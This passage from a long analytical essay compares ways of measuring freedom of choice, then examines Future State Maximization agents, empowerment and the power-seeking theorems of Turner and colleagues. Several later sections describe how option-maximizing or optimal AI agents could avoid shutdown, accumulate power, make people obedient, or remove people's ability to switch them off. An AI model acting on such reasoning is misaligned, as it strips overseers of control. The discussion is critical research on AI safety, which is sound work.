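In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) report what the general public thinks of such cases. In 2021 they asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the insurance plans of two men who needed minor surgery. Each plan covered a list of hospitals, with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. When one plan covered three mediocre hospitals and the other covered a single much better one, 68.5% said that the man with three had more freedom of choice, but 72.5% said that the other man had the better plan. When a terrible hospital, rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort, was added to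 a list of two good ones, 55% thought that it increased freedom, but only a quarter thought that it improved the plan and slightly more thought that it made the plan worse. Ferreira and colleagues classed 68% of participants as ranking freedom by the number of hospitals covered, but only 16% as ranking the plans overall that way.

So people use "freedom of choice" to mean roughly the number of options, but their view of what matters is closer to Sen's objection. When a third hospital had almost the same ratings as the first two, 73% of participants said that adding it increased freedom, compared with 75% for a clearly different hospital. This result is less informative about near-duplicates, because hospitals with similar ratings still have different buildings and staff, and a patient may care about that more than a driver cares about paint.

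### Repairs by difference and by preference

Pattanaik and Xu returned to near-duplicates in 2000. Their later rule, as Ryan describes it, starts from a list of which alternatives are similar to which. It sorts the menu into as few groups as possible, with all the alternatives in a group similar to one another, and counts the groups. The two cars form one group and the train another. This works if similarity is a matter of yes or no, but it ignores degrees of similarity. If a bus and a coach are not listed as similar, they count as two, just as a bus and a rowing boat do.

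Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert's 1993 proposal, which Ryan also describes, treats alternatives as points in a space with dimensions such as price and travel time. A new alternative adds range only if it lies outside the area that the existing ones span. By this measure, a tram halfway between a slow, cheap bus and a fast, expensive taxi in both price and travel time adds nothing, even though most commuters might take it.

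Neither repair answers Sen, who wanted the value of the alternatives to matter. The standard method in economics values a menu by its best element. Foster tests it on Jill, a graduate who wants to become a civil engineer and does. The standard method rates her position the same whether she could have entered any profession or only that one, so it gives choosing no value of its own. Foster then supposes that Jill might come to prefer teaching, which makes a menu with both professions worth more to her than a menu with only one. On this approach, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best element is at least as good under every preference she might come to have. This is the same as the standard method when only one preference is possible. If every conceivable preference is possible, a count based on this approach equals the plain count of 1990. Plain counting is therefore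 a reasonable measure for somebody who knows nothing about what the person may want, but designers usually know something about it.

Measuring freedom by preferences can hide a loss of options if people's preferences adapt to the loss. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer but eventually comes to prefer farming after a new government bans medical schools. One can compare his freedom before and after the ban with a rule from Clemens Puppe and Xu: pool the two menus of options, identify the favourites in the pool, and count how many each menu contains. By Bob's old preferences, the earlier menu contains one favourite and the later menu none. By his new preferences, each contains one, so the ban has not reduced his freedom under this rule. Costella thinks preferences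 can still be used to measure freedom if they help identify which alternatives would let Bob express what he cares about, even if only by rejecting them. Without such a safeguard, a system that persuades users not to want what it cannot provide will score as well as one that provides it.

It may be impossible to satisfy everybody's intuitions about how much freedom a menu offers. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out five plausible conditions that cannot all hold. Among them are that adding alternatives never reduces the valuable freedom a menu offers, that a single alternative offers none, and that alternatives which any rational person must rank below those already available add none. A menu with one excellent alternative and two poor ones illustrates the difficulty. If reasonable people disagree about which of the poor ones is better, those two alone offer some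 freedom, and adding the excellent one cannot reduce it. But if one starts with the excellent alternative, which offers no freedom by itself, the poor ones seem to add none.

Foster also reports Walter Bossert's objection that the theorem assumes complete control, meaning that a person always gets what she picks from the menu. The visitor in the lift isn't guaranteed to get what they pick.

### Entropy of the alternatives taken

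A designer with usage records may prefer to measure what people do. If a person takes alternative *i* in a share *pᵢ* of cases, the entropy of her choices is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

The entropy of a visitor's choices, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out which alternative she took. If she presses each of four buttons a quarter of the time, the entropy is 2 bits. If she presses the first button 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, it falls to about 0.85 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 1.8, so her choices are about as varied as if she used 1.8 buttons equally often.

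Entropy is practical because the designer needs no theory of similarity or preference, and adding options that nobody takes does not change it. But it measures what a person does rather than what she can do. The visitor may go to the first room so often because her office is there, though she could go anywhere else tomorrow. A designer who wanted to raise the entropy would have to make her office harder to reach.

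Randomness also raises entropy. If a fault made every button send the visitor to a random room, the entropy of the rooms she reaches would be 2 bits, the highest possible, even though she would no longer control where she goes.

### Empowerment

To remove this fault, one can subtract whatever variety is due to chance. Let *A* be the action and *S*′ the state that follows. The information that the action carries into the state is

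*I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*),

where the last term is the entropy that remains in the state for somebody who already knows the action. With the faulty lift, knowing the button does not help at all in predicting the room, so both terms are 2 bits and the information is zero.

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the largest value that this information can take, over all the ways in which the agent might distribute its actions:

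*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′).

Engineers call the same quantity channel capacity, the most information that a channel, such as a telegraph line, can carry reliably. Here the channel runs from what an agent does now to the state it finds later. For longer plans, *A* stands for a sequence of actions and *S*′ for the state at the end of it.

If each of four buttons always leads to its own room, the visitor's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons lead to the same room, she can reach only three rooms, and her empowerment is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which she attains by choosing each room equally often. Near-duplicate options are therefore counted as one if they lead to the same state, without a list of which options are similar.

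Now suppose that each button works with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes her to one of the other three rooms, with probability 0.1 each. If she presses the buttons equally often, the entropy of the rooms is still 2 bits. Once we know which button she pressed, the remaining entropy is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 1.36 bits. The difference, 0.64 bits, is the empowerment, because the buttons all fail in the same way and no other way of pressing them gives a higher figure. The visitor still has four buttons, but they give her less control than a reliable switch with two positions, which would give her 1 bit.

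Empowerment describes what an agent could do at best. Effective empowerment is the same information computed for the way the agent actually behaves. For the visitor who goes to her office 85% of the time, it is 0.85 bits with reliable buttons and about 0.23 bits with unreliable ones. If she always went to her office, it would be zero. Effective empowerment usefully ignores possibilities that a person never uses, perhaps because she has never heard of them. But someone who wants the same thing every day and always gets it has no effective empowerment, so using it as a design target would favour restlessness even in people who are satisfied.

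Ordinary empowerment avoids this, but it is calculated for an imagined person who chooses actions to make their results as informative as possible, which nobody has any reason to do. Sen's objection also applies in full, since four prison cells count as 2 bits if the visitor can choose which one to sit in. Methods for training assistants often estimate one of the two quantities anyway, because neither requires anyone to say what people want.

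### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection with attaining goals, which they take to be central to power. They define a goal as a set of states in which a person would have what she wants. For each possible goal *g* and state *s*, they compute a capability *C*, which is 1 if *s* already belongs to the goal. Otherwise

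*C*(*s*) = γ × the expected value of *C*(*s*′),

where *s*′ is the next state and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts for delay. If the process ends without reaching the goal, *C* is 0. The result is the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced for every step it takes. Her power is then

log₂ Σ *C*^ζ,

summed over all possible goals, with an exponent ζ greater than 1.

With reliable buttons and no discount, each of the four rooms has *C* = 1, so the power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two buttons lead to the same room, three goals remain and the power is 1.58 bits. With the unreliable buttons, each room has *C* = 0.7, so for ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 0.49 = 1.96 and the power is about 0.97 bits.

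Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from axioms. For a single goal, they require that the capability depend only on the probabilities of the various courses of events, and that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach and 1 exactly when the person has attained it. Before she attains the goal, the capability may depend only on the capabilities she might have one step later, and it must rise when those rise. If two situations share a possible successor, the value of that successor must not affect which of them ranks higher. These axioms imply that the capability is an average of later capabilities after some rescaling, but they do not determine the rescaling, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

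The first axiom for combining goals is neutrality, which means that power depends on how many goals a person can reach and how well she can reach them, but not on which goals they are. Greater capability for any goal must increase power, and adding an unreachable goal must leave it unchanged. Together with another condition that rules out interactions between goals, these axioms imply that one measures power by adding up some function of the capabilities.

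Three more axioms determine the function. First, concentrating capability on a few goals must count for more than spreading it thinly, which expresses a preference for reliability. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. The first has two goals with *C* = 1, and the second has four with *C* = ½. For ζ = 2, the squares of these values sum to 2 for the first person and 1 for the second, which gives them one bit and zero bits. With ζ = 1, they would have one bit each. Second, delaying every goal by the same factor must not change which of two situations ranks higher, and only a power of *C* has this property. Finally, the power in two unconnected situations must add up, which requires the logarithm. Someone who can choose one of four rooms in one building and, independently, one of four in another has 16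 combinations and should have 2 + 2 = 4 bits.

The value of the exponent ζ remains open. For the unreliable buttons, ζ = 1 would give 1.49 bits, well above the empowerment of 0.64, and ζ = 3 would give 0.46, below it. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. They suggest that the visitor's power should be as far below zero when chance controls everything as it is above zero when she does. If she controls everything, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If chance does, and each button leads to a random room, each goal has *C* = ¼, and ζ = 2 gives −2 bits.

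The argument doesn't fit well with another of their conditions, that every state must belong to some goal. The visitor's current position in the lift is a state too. If this counts as a goal that she has already attained, the sum can never fall below 1 and her power can never be negative. The two cases then give 2.32 and 0.32 bits, which are no longer symmetric, and the unreliable buttons give 1.57 bits instead of 0.97. Heitzig and Potham set the condition aside when they compare their measure with empowerment, and the figures here are calculated without it too.

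One advantage of the measure is that it includes what a person knows. *C* is the probability that she reaches the goal given how she would actually try, including her mistakes. Suppose the buttons work perfectly but their labels have worn off, so she presses the right button half the time and one of the other three otherwise. Each room then has *C* = ½, and her power is log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because the button still determines the room. Effective empowerment is also 2 bits if she uses all four buttons equally often. She has lost the connection between the room she wants and the button she presses, which neither quantity measures because neither includes her wishes. New labels would restore her goal-attainment power to 2 bits without adding any buttons. For the same reason, a menu can become too long for a person who makes mistakes.

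The cases are compared below in bits, with ζ = 2 and no discount. Each case has four buttons, which the visitor presses equally often.

| The lift | Entropy of rooms reached | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button has its own room | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two buttons share a room | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Each button works with probability 0.7 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Buttons work but have no labels | 2 | 2 | 0 |
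| Every button leads to a random room | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Heitzig and Potham prove that for a fully rational person whose goals are single outcomes, their measure with ζ = 1 is never smaller than empowerment. With ζ = 2 it is never smaller than a stricter quantity, which subtracts the remaining entropy *H*(*S*′ | *A*) a second time. For the unreliable buttons that quantity is 0.64 − 1.36, or about −0.71 bits, which is a poor estimate of the measure's actual value, 0.97.

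The measure requires somebody to list the goals and to supply a model of how people behave when they pursue each one. If the model is wrong, so is the score. Neutrality repeats Pattanaik and Xu's first condition with goals in place of alternatives, so the same objections apply. Four prison cells are still worth 2 bits if the goals are cells. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list may divide some goals into many more variants than others, which distorts the result and leaves it open to manipulation. They also mention weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. This would partly answer Sen, but the measure would then have Bob's problem, because a goal that he has given up would lose its weight.

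### Where the numbers come from

The figures above depend on treating the room as the only difference that matters. Suppose that two of the four rooms differ only in their wallpaper. If the designer leaves wallpaper out of the description, the visitor has 1.58 bits instead of 2. If he keeps all four rooms and also records the second at which she arrives, and she can time her arrival to any second within a minute, she has 4 × 60 = 240 possible results, or 7.9 bits. A clock that shows tenths of a second adds another 3.3 bits. Her situation is the same in all these cases, but the number of bits depends on which differences the designer records. The same problem arises in a plain count, as with the red and the blue car, and in choosing the categories for a record of usage.

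Adding details that the visitor cannot influence can lower her goal-attainment power without changing her empowerment. Suppose the designer adds the weather to the description, and it will rain with probability one half whatever the visitor does. Her empowerment stays at 2 bits because her actions don't affect the weather. But if every combination of room and weather is now a separate goal, there are eight goals, each with *C* = ½, and her goal-attainment power drops to log₂ (8 × ¼) = 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham (2025) warned in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their work, that single-state goals behave badly when one refines the model. If each goal is a room, whatever the weather, her power returns to 2 bits, but the designer has to decide which states belong together. The 2026 version instead makes every state a goal so that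 nobody can tamper with the list, but the designer then makes the same decision when describing the states.

Broad goals can change the result just as much. If each button in a lift serving four rooms takes the visitor to one of the three rooms other than its own, with equal probability, she can be sure of avoiding any one room but not of reaching it. Her empowerment is 2 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits. If her goals are to reach each of the four rooms, each goal has *C* = ⅓ and her power is −1.17 bits. Adding four goals, each of avoiding one room, would make sense for someone hiding from a colleague, and it raises her power to 2.15 bits.

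The number of choices also depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose that three of the rooms are dead ends and the fourth opens onto a corridor with 13 further rooms. One step ahead, the visitor can reach four places. Two steps ahead, if she can also stay in a dead end, she can reach 16, or 4 bits. But if a guard takes everyone back to the lobby at closing time, her empowerment over the whole day is zero, since all her actions lead to the same final state. With the four original rooms as goals, her goal-attainment power does not fall to zero, because a goal counts once she has reached it, even if she has to leave later. It depends on the horizon through the discount instead. With γ = 0.9, it is 1.70 bits for four rooms one step away and 1.39 bits for four rooms two steps away.

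Von Foerster held observers responsible for the distinctions they draw, so he would have expected this. A designer who reports that a lift offers 2 bits of choice tells us which differences he considers important, just as Mr X tells us about himself when he calls a painting obscene. The point is stronger here than it was for the ten digits, because a finer clock can add choices to the count without limit, while the choice of language could make only a limited difference.

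Once a designer has settled the states, the goals and the horizon, the number of choices still depends on whether the buttons work, which is a fact independent of the observer. Some comparisons also hold under different descriptions. For example, repairing the unreliable buttons raises both empowerment and goal-attainment power whether or not the description includes the wallpaper, the weather or the second of arrival, as long as one looks no further than the rooms. Such comparisons are more trustworthy than any single figure, and they are usually what a designer needs, since the imperative is to increase the number of choices.

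Pangaro's example of the guest with the nut allergy shows that choices should be counted using the distinctions that matter to the person choosing. If every dish is a separate goal, the menu of forty dishes gives her log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. If only the two dishes she can safely eat are goals, it gives her one bit. The four formulas give no basis for preferring the second description, so the designer has to get it from the guest. The designer should also publish the description with the number, because otherwise he can raise the number by rewriting the description without changing what the kitchen serves.

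## Machines that keep their own options open

A designer who has decided how to count choices must also decide whose to count. Taken literally, the imperative "Act always so as to increase the number of choices" means that whoever acts should increase their own choices, since it mentions nobody else. FSX algorithms make an agent do this, and in 2020 Hannes Hornischer, Simon Plakolb, Georg Jäger and Manfred Füllsack argued that these algorithms put the imperative into computable form. Some AI safety researchers fear this behaviour, because a machine can better keep its own options open if it stops people from switching it off.

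### How Future State Maximization works

An FSX agent needs no goal and no reward. It needs a model that predicts, at least roughly, where its actions lead. With this model it repeats five steps:

1. Copy the present situation into the model.
2. For each action now available, simulate many futures that begin with that action and continue at random up to a fixed horizon.
3. Score how diverse the resulting states are, for example by counting the distinct ones or computing their entropy.
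4. Take the action with the highest score in the real world.
5. Observe the new situation and start again.

Suppose a robot stands on a floor of 9 × 9 squares and can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. Within three steps it can reach 25 squares from the middle of the floor, 16 from the middle of a wall and 10 from a corner. A robot in a corner can reach 10 squares within three further steps if it stays put and 13 if it first moves one square along a wall, so it moves. It keeps moving away from the walls until none is close enough to limit where it can go. If one square is a pit with no way out, the robot avoids it without being specifically programmed to, because it could reach no other square from there.

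The random simulations only estimate these numbers. If the robot picks each of its five actions equally often, it reaches a square three steps away in a straight line in about one of every 125 runs, so a set of 100 runs has about a 45% chance of never reaching it.

The designer still has to choose the horizon and the description of the states, as with the lift. On a floor without pits, a robot that looks 16 steps ahead can reach all 81 squares from anywhere, so every action scores the same. If the description includes a log of the robot's past actions, even pushing against a wall produces a new state. Three steps then lead to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different states wherever the robot stands, so leaving a corner doesn't improve its score. The method needs no reward function, but the designer's decision about which differences matter determines much of what a reward function would otherwise determine.

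### From a balanced pole to a flock

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer gave the idea its best-known form in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They proposed a force

*F* = *T* ∇*S*(*τ*),

where *S*(*τ*) is the entropy of the paths that a system might take during the next *τ* seconds, ∇*S* points in the direction in which that entropy grows fastest, and *T* sets the strength of the force. They applied it in a simulation to a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force swung the pole up and kept it upright. From the upright position a small push on the cart can send the pole almost anywhere, while a hanging pole needs a long run-up. In another simulation a disc used a smaller disc to free a third from a tube, which Wissner-Gross and Freer compared to the use of tools by animals.

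No such force acts on a real pole, so somebody has to compute it and push the cart accordingly. The result shows that keeping options open is enough to balance a pole when the model is accurate and the designer counts options as positions of the cart and the pole, but not that intelligence in general works this way.

Sergio Hernández Cerezo and Guillem Duran Ballester turned the idea into a faster planning method in *Fractal AI* (2018) and tested it on 55 Atari games. Their program simulates the futures of many players at once. It replaces players in unpromising positions with copies of better-placed ones, and favours positions far from the rest so that the players stay spread out. *Fractal AI* reports beating some of the best results of the time with fewer than 1,000 samples per action, compared with 3 million for standard tree search. But the program also used the game score and could copy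 and rerun the game at will, so its results are weak evidence of what an agent can achieve just by keeping its options open. Atari games are also no longer a hard test, since DeepMind's Agent57, which learned from the score, passed the human reference level on all 57 games of the usual benchmark in 2020.

*Intrinsically Motivated Collective Motion* (2019), by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, simulated birds that had no score to maximise. Each bird saw the rest of the flock as a pattern on a simple retina and moved to maximise the number of different views it expected to be able to reach. The birds stayed together, flew in the same direction and mostly avoided collisions, although no rule required this. A neural network trained on the simulated flights learned to imitate the behaviour without searching through possible futures. This is the best evidence that agents which look after their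 own options can end up cooperating, but all the birds had the same abilities and followed the same rule, and none could gain by confining the others.

Hornischer's group illustrated the method with an agent on a finite grid and then ran three simulations. In the first, leaders emerged within a group, and in the second, FSX steered a swarm of aquatic robots. In the third, the agent had to build its own model by recording how likely each action was to take it from one state to another. This addresses a weakness in the method, since a robot outside a computer game has no perfect copy of its world to experiment on.

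An FSX robot that reaches the middle of the floor gains no options by leaving. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead proposed agents that maximise the variety of their actions and the states they visit, added up over the whole future. These agents move about and use their options. A simulated cart of this kind swings its pole through many angles instead of holding it still. The agents also avoid death, because a dead agent adds no further variety.

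### A computational form of the imperative?

In November 2020, Hornischer and his co-authors published *Foresight Rather than Hindsight?* in the journal *Constructivist Foundations*. They offered FSX as an alternative to machine learning from past data, and suggested that it could find highly resilient states when conditions change suddenly, as the climate may. They held that FSX corresponds to the ethical imperative. Both are meant to increase future possibilities, and neither specifies a goal for those possibilities to serve. The journal printed the article with several commentaries, including ones by Herminghaus and Robert Lowe, and a response.

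The mildest objection came from Rovenskaya and Strelkovskii (2020), in *Control and Behavior*, who accepted the similarity but called FSX a computational overlap with the imperative, not an interpretation of it. They also connected both ideas to robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work under a range of conditions nobody can predict exactly. Robust control guards against the worst case, which FSX does not. If one action leads to 100 possible states, five of them ruinous, and another leads to 50 states, all tolerable, a robust controller takes the second action, while an FSX agent that counts states takes the first.

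In *The relationship of future state maximization and von foerster's ethical imperative* (2020), researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, where work on empowerment began, criticised the use of FSX as an umbrella term. The term covers methods that can recommend opposite actions. For example, an agent might have to choose between a room with four doors, each leading somewhere else, and a room with one door and a screen that shows one of a thousand pictures at random. An agent that counts distinct futures prefers the room with the screen, because it offers 1,000 futures rather than four. An agent that maximises empowerment, the information its actions can carry into later states, prefers the room with four doors, because its choice of door can carry 2 bits, while in the other room its actions can carry none.

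This difference matters more when the variety comes from people. A person who walks freely among four rooms gives a nearby machine four possible futures but no empowerment, because the machine does not determine where the person goes. If the person obeys the machine's instructions, the machine gains 2 bits of empowerment. So a machine that counts futures may leave people alone because their free movement adds to the count, while a machine that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to make them obedient. Anyone who calls FSX a form of the imperative needs to say which kind of machine they mean.

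Lowe titled his commentary *Maximization of Future Internal States?*, and it also matters whether the states being counted are inside or outside the machine. The robot on the floor could count the squares it can reach or the charge levels its battery can have. If it counted only battery levels, it would ignore everything on the floor except the charger.

Dodig-Crnkovic called FSX a metaphysical mechanism, in von Foerster's sense of metaphysics as deciding undecidable questions, and asked for dialogue in addition to it. She also argued that an agent can have unlimited freedom within a simulation without solving the problem the simulation represents, so the connection between the two is what matters. During Covid-19, for example, models helped people foresee how the pandemic might develop, but people still had to discuss which of the possible futures they valued. She granted that there was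 a precedent. Ricardo Uribe, who worked in von Foerster's laboratory, wrote the first programs to display autopoiesis, the process by which a living system keeps producing itself, and his co-authors must have thought the programs representative enough. But she doubted whether such an analogy could extend from cells to human ethics, and the simulations of poles, birds and robots do not resolve that doubt.

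In the harshest reply, *Foresight AND Hindsight*, Nadin denied that FSX involves foresight at all. He described it as the kind of tree search that chess programs use, followed by a function that returns the largest number. He distinguished prediction, which extends a pattern from past data, from anticipation, in which a living thing acts on what it has learned and changes the situation. He added that nobody had proved that FSX corresponds to the imperative and that nobody could, because choices in life are open-ended while algorithmic computation is decidable by definition.

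That last premise is wrong. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, so even questions about algorithms can be undecidable. It also matters little that FSX is a search, since a person who considers where each option leads before choosing is searching too. But Nadin was right that a fixed list of states cannot contain every choice a person might have, since people keep inventing new ones. An FSX agent can only add to its options from the possibilities its description already includes.

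Hornischer, Plakolb and colleagues (2020), in *Authors' Response FSX Models and Their Building Blocks*, replied that the commentaries had made it necessary to clarify several core terms, and discussed whether FSX is compatible with the imperative. That it is compatible is a weaker claim than that it is an interpretation of the imperative, and easier to defend. A machine can certainly help somebody follow the imperative.

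The stronger claim fails on von Foerster's own terms. Under his metaphysical postulate, we can decide only undecidable questions. The rules determine which action leaves the most squares within reach, so the FSX robot computes the answer rather than deciding it. The decision was made by whoever chose to build the robot that way, and they are responsible for it. The robot also resembles the gentleman in the bowler hat before he accepts the principle of relativity, because its model includes other people only as obstacles or sources of variety, never as beings whose own choices matter. Von Foerster derived his imperative in 1973 by rejecting that position.

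### Why most goals favour staying switched on

An FSX machine avoids shutdown because its designer made options its aim. Machines with quite different aims may avoid it too, for the reason that one can pursue most goals better with more options than with fewer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such widely useful aims convergent instrumental values. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares formalised the idea in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), for an agent that allocates resources among separate regions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, then developed the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do. (Alexander Turner, who led the work, is not the Turner of the flock.)

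The theory concerns Markov decision processes. Such a process has a finite number of states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function attaches a number to every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted by γ, as in goal-attainment power. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

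POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward at *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the most discounted reward that the agent can collect from there, and the average runs over the reward functions it might have. They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state, so its power is ½, the average of one random number. An agent that can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With *n* such states to choose from, the power is *n*/(*n* + 1). It rises with every option but stays below 1, whereas the number of bits grows without limit.

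These figures depend on the assumption that rewards are independent and random. A reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else makes shutdown the most powerful state. To avoid relying on one such assumption, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of redistributing its rewards among the states. Suppose a robot can end up either switched off or switched on in the workshop, the garden or the library, and these four outcomes have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and in the other 18 the robot does best to stay on. If it could settle in any of 999 places while switched on, shutdown would be best in only one out of every thousand orders.

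In the theorem, "most" refers to this count. If the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, then for every reward function, at least as many redistributions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The proof works by swapping the rewards of matching states. The swap turns any reward function that makes the smaller set strictly better into one that makes the larger set strictly better, and it never turns two different functions into the same one.

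The conditions are demanding. The process must be finite, the agent must see its full state, and its policy must be optimal. Swapping states in pairs must match the smaller set of options with part of the larger, and neither set may overlap with the remaining options in ways that distort the count. The general result about shutdown also requires an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 considers only the next state's reward, so if rewards are identically distributed, it is as likely to enter a dead end as a corridor with a hundred doors.

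Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man. If a ghost kills the player immediately after a left turn, the game ends in a single state that never changes, while other directions keep thousands of long-run patterns available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

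Seeking power can even mean taking a longer route. In one of their examples, one road gives access to three final states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. With random rewards, the first road offers more power, ¾ against ⅔. But two times out of three, the best state is on the direct road, and an agent that knows its rewards takes that road. An FSX agent has no particular goal, so it always takes the first road, and in that respect it seeks power more consistently than the optimal agents in the theorem.

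### How far the theorem reaches

David Thorstad makes three criticisms in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the fear that machines will permanently disempower humanity. He compares such a machine to himself. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that a machine benefits from power therefore does not show that it would accept a catastrophe to get it.

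Thorstad also objects that the argument about shutdown explains why a machine that already aims to disempower people would resist being switched off, but not why it would have that aim. A machine whose goal is to save whales is better able to do so if it has more power in Turner's sense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve options but argued that disempowering people could close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

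The formula for random rewards gives Thorstad some support. An agent with 100 final states to choose from can expect a best reward of about 0.990, and doubling the number of states raises this only to 0.995. An agent would be unlikely to start a war for so small a gain. But an exactly optimal agent takes any gain, however small, if it loses nothing by taking it. The low value of further options therefore protects people only if the agent loses something by harming them.

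Thorstad's cleverest objection uses a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the machine can move among freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland over remaining in the world. If one accepts this, engineers have an easy way to retire dangerous machines. The alternative is to reply that an intelligent machine would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, but this abandons the counting of states on which the argument about shutdown rested.

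This is the same problem as with the red and the blue car. "Switched off" counts as one state only because no one has distinguished being off on Monday from being off on Tuesday. If an agent has a goal, that goal can determine which differences matter. An FSX agent has no goal, so it would enter Dreamland and stay there unless its designer had specified that the differences between sheep don't matter much.

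Thorstad also questions whether counting redistributed rewards tells us much about any actual machine. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would describe a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one, because neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. In a footnote to another version of their paper, they concede that a reward function describes a trained agent's goals only in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning.

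Two later papers loosen the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the analysis from optimal agents to others, including agents that choose at random and agents that learn from their environment. The argument depends on being able to redirect the agent towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. If more of the possible outcomes require the agent to stay on, most settings of the parameter lead it to stay on. This answers the objection that real machines are not optimal, but it does not resolve Thorstad's question about training, because engineers do not pick the settings at random.

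*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time. It uses finite decision trees and lets the agent value the final outcomes in any way, though it still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Christian Tarsney, who knew an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, concluded that the claim that power is a convergent goal contains at least an element of truth. He also proved that no notion of power that most goals favour can rank all the options an agent may face. For instance, whether command of a laboratory gives a machine more power than command of a ship may depend on the machine's goals. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

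The theorems are therefore mathematically valid, and the dispute is about what they predict for machines that people train with some care. Neither outcome would help FSX much. Thorstad's strongest points are that a machine has other values besides power and that its training selects those values. An FSX machine's only value is keeping its options open, and its designer chose that value deliberately. Even without the theorems, it follows that the machine will avoid an off switch if its model includes one and counts being off as a single state.

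### Adding everyone's choices together

Von Foerster's 1984 wording could keep a machine from preserving its own options at other people's expense: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." If "total" includes everyone's choices, a machine that locks ten people in a room to keep its own options open has to count the choices they lose. Whether this protects them depends on how the machine's choices and theirs are added together.

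Suppose ten people have 16 choices each and a machine has 1,000. Taking over their workshop would give the machine 2,000 choices and leave each person with 2. Simply adding everyone's choices raises the total from 1,160 to 2,020, so the machine should take over. Adding them in bits, which amounts to counting the combinations of everybody's independent choices, lowers the total from about 50 bits to about 21, so it should not. Bits protect the people here because an extra choice counts for less when there are already many. But if the takeover gave the machine control of 40 independent switches, it would gain 40 bits while the people lost 30, and the total would rise again. No way of adding is safe as long as the sum includes the machine's own choices and these can grow without limit.

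The designer can leave the machine's own options out of the sum. The machine then has no reason to keep them open for their own sake, but it may still do so as a means of giving people more choices. Tarsney repeats a well-known remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and a machine that has been switched off can't widen anyone's choices either. People's ability to switch it off is one of their choices, worth one bit if they have no other way to affect whether it runs. If the machine predicted that staying on would give them two bits, the sum alone would give it a reason to remove that ability.

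The "I" in von Foerster's sentence is a better answer to the safety objection than the word "total". An FSX program cannot adopt a resolution, so the "I" has to be the designer. A designer who has resolved to increase everybody's choices has no reason to build a machine that protects its own. He would also have to ask whether people could still switch the machine off, since the resolution leaves him responsible for what he builds. On this reading the imperative does not recommend power-seeking machines. But this protection depends on the designer's judgement, and it is lost once he gives the machine the sentence as an objective. When von Foerster spoke of increasing the total, he was one person among others who had roughly as many choices as he did, so adding up their choices could do little harm.

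## Assistants that widen a person's choices

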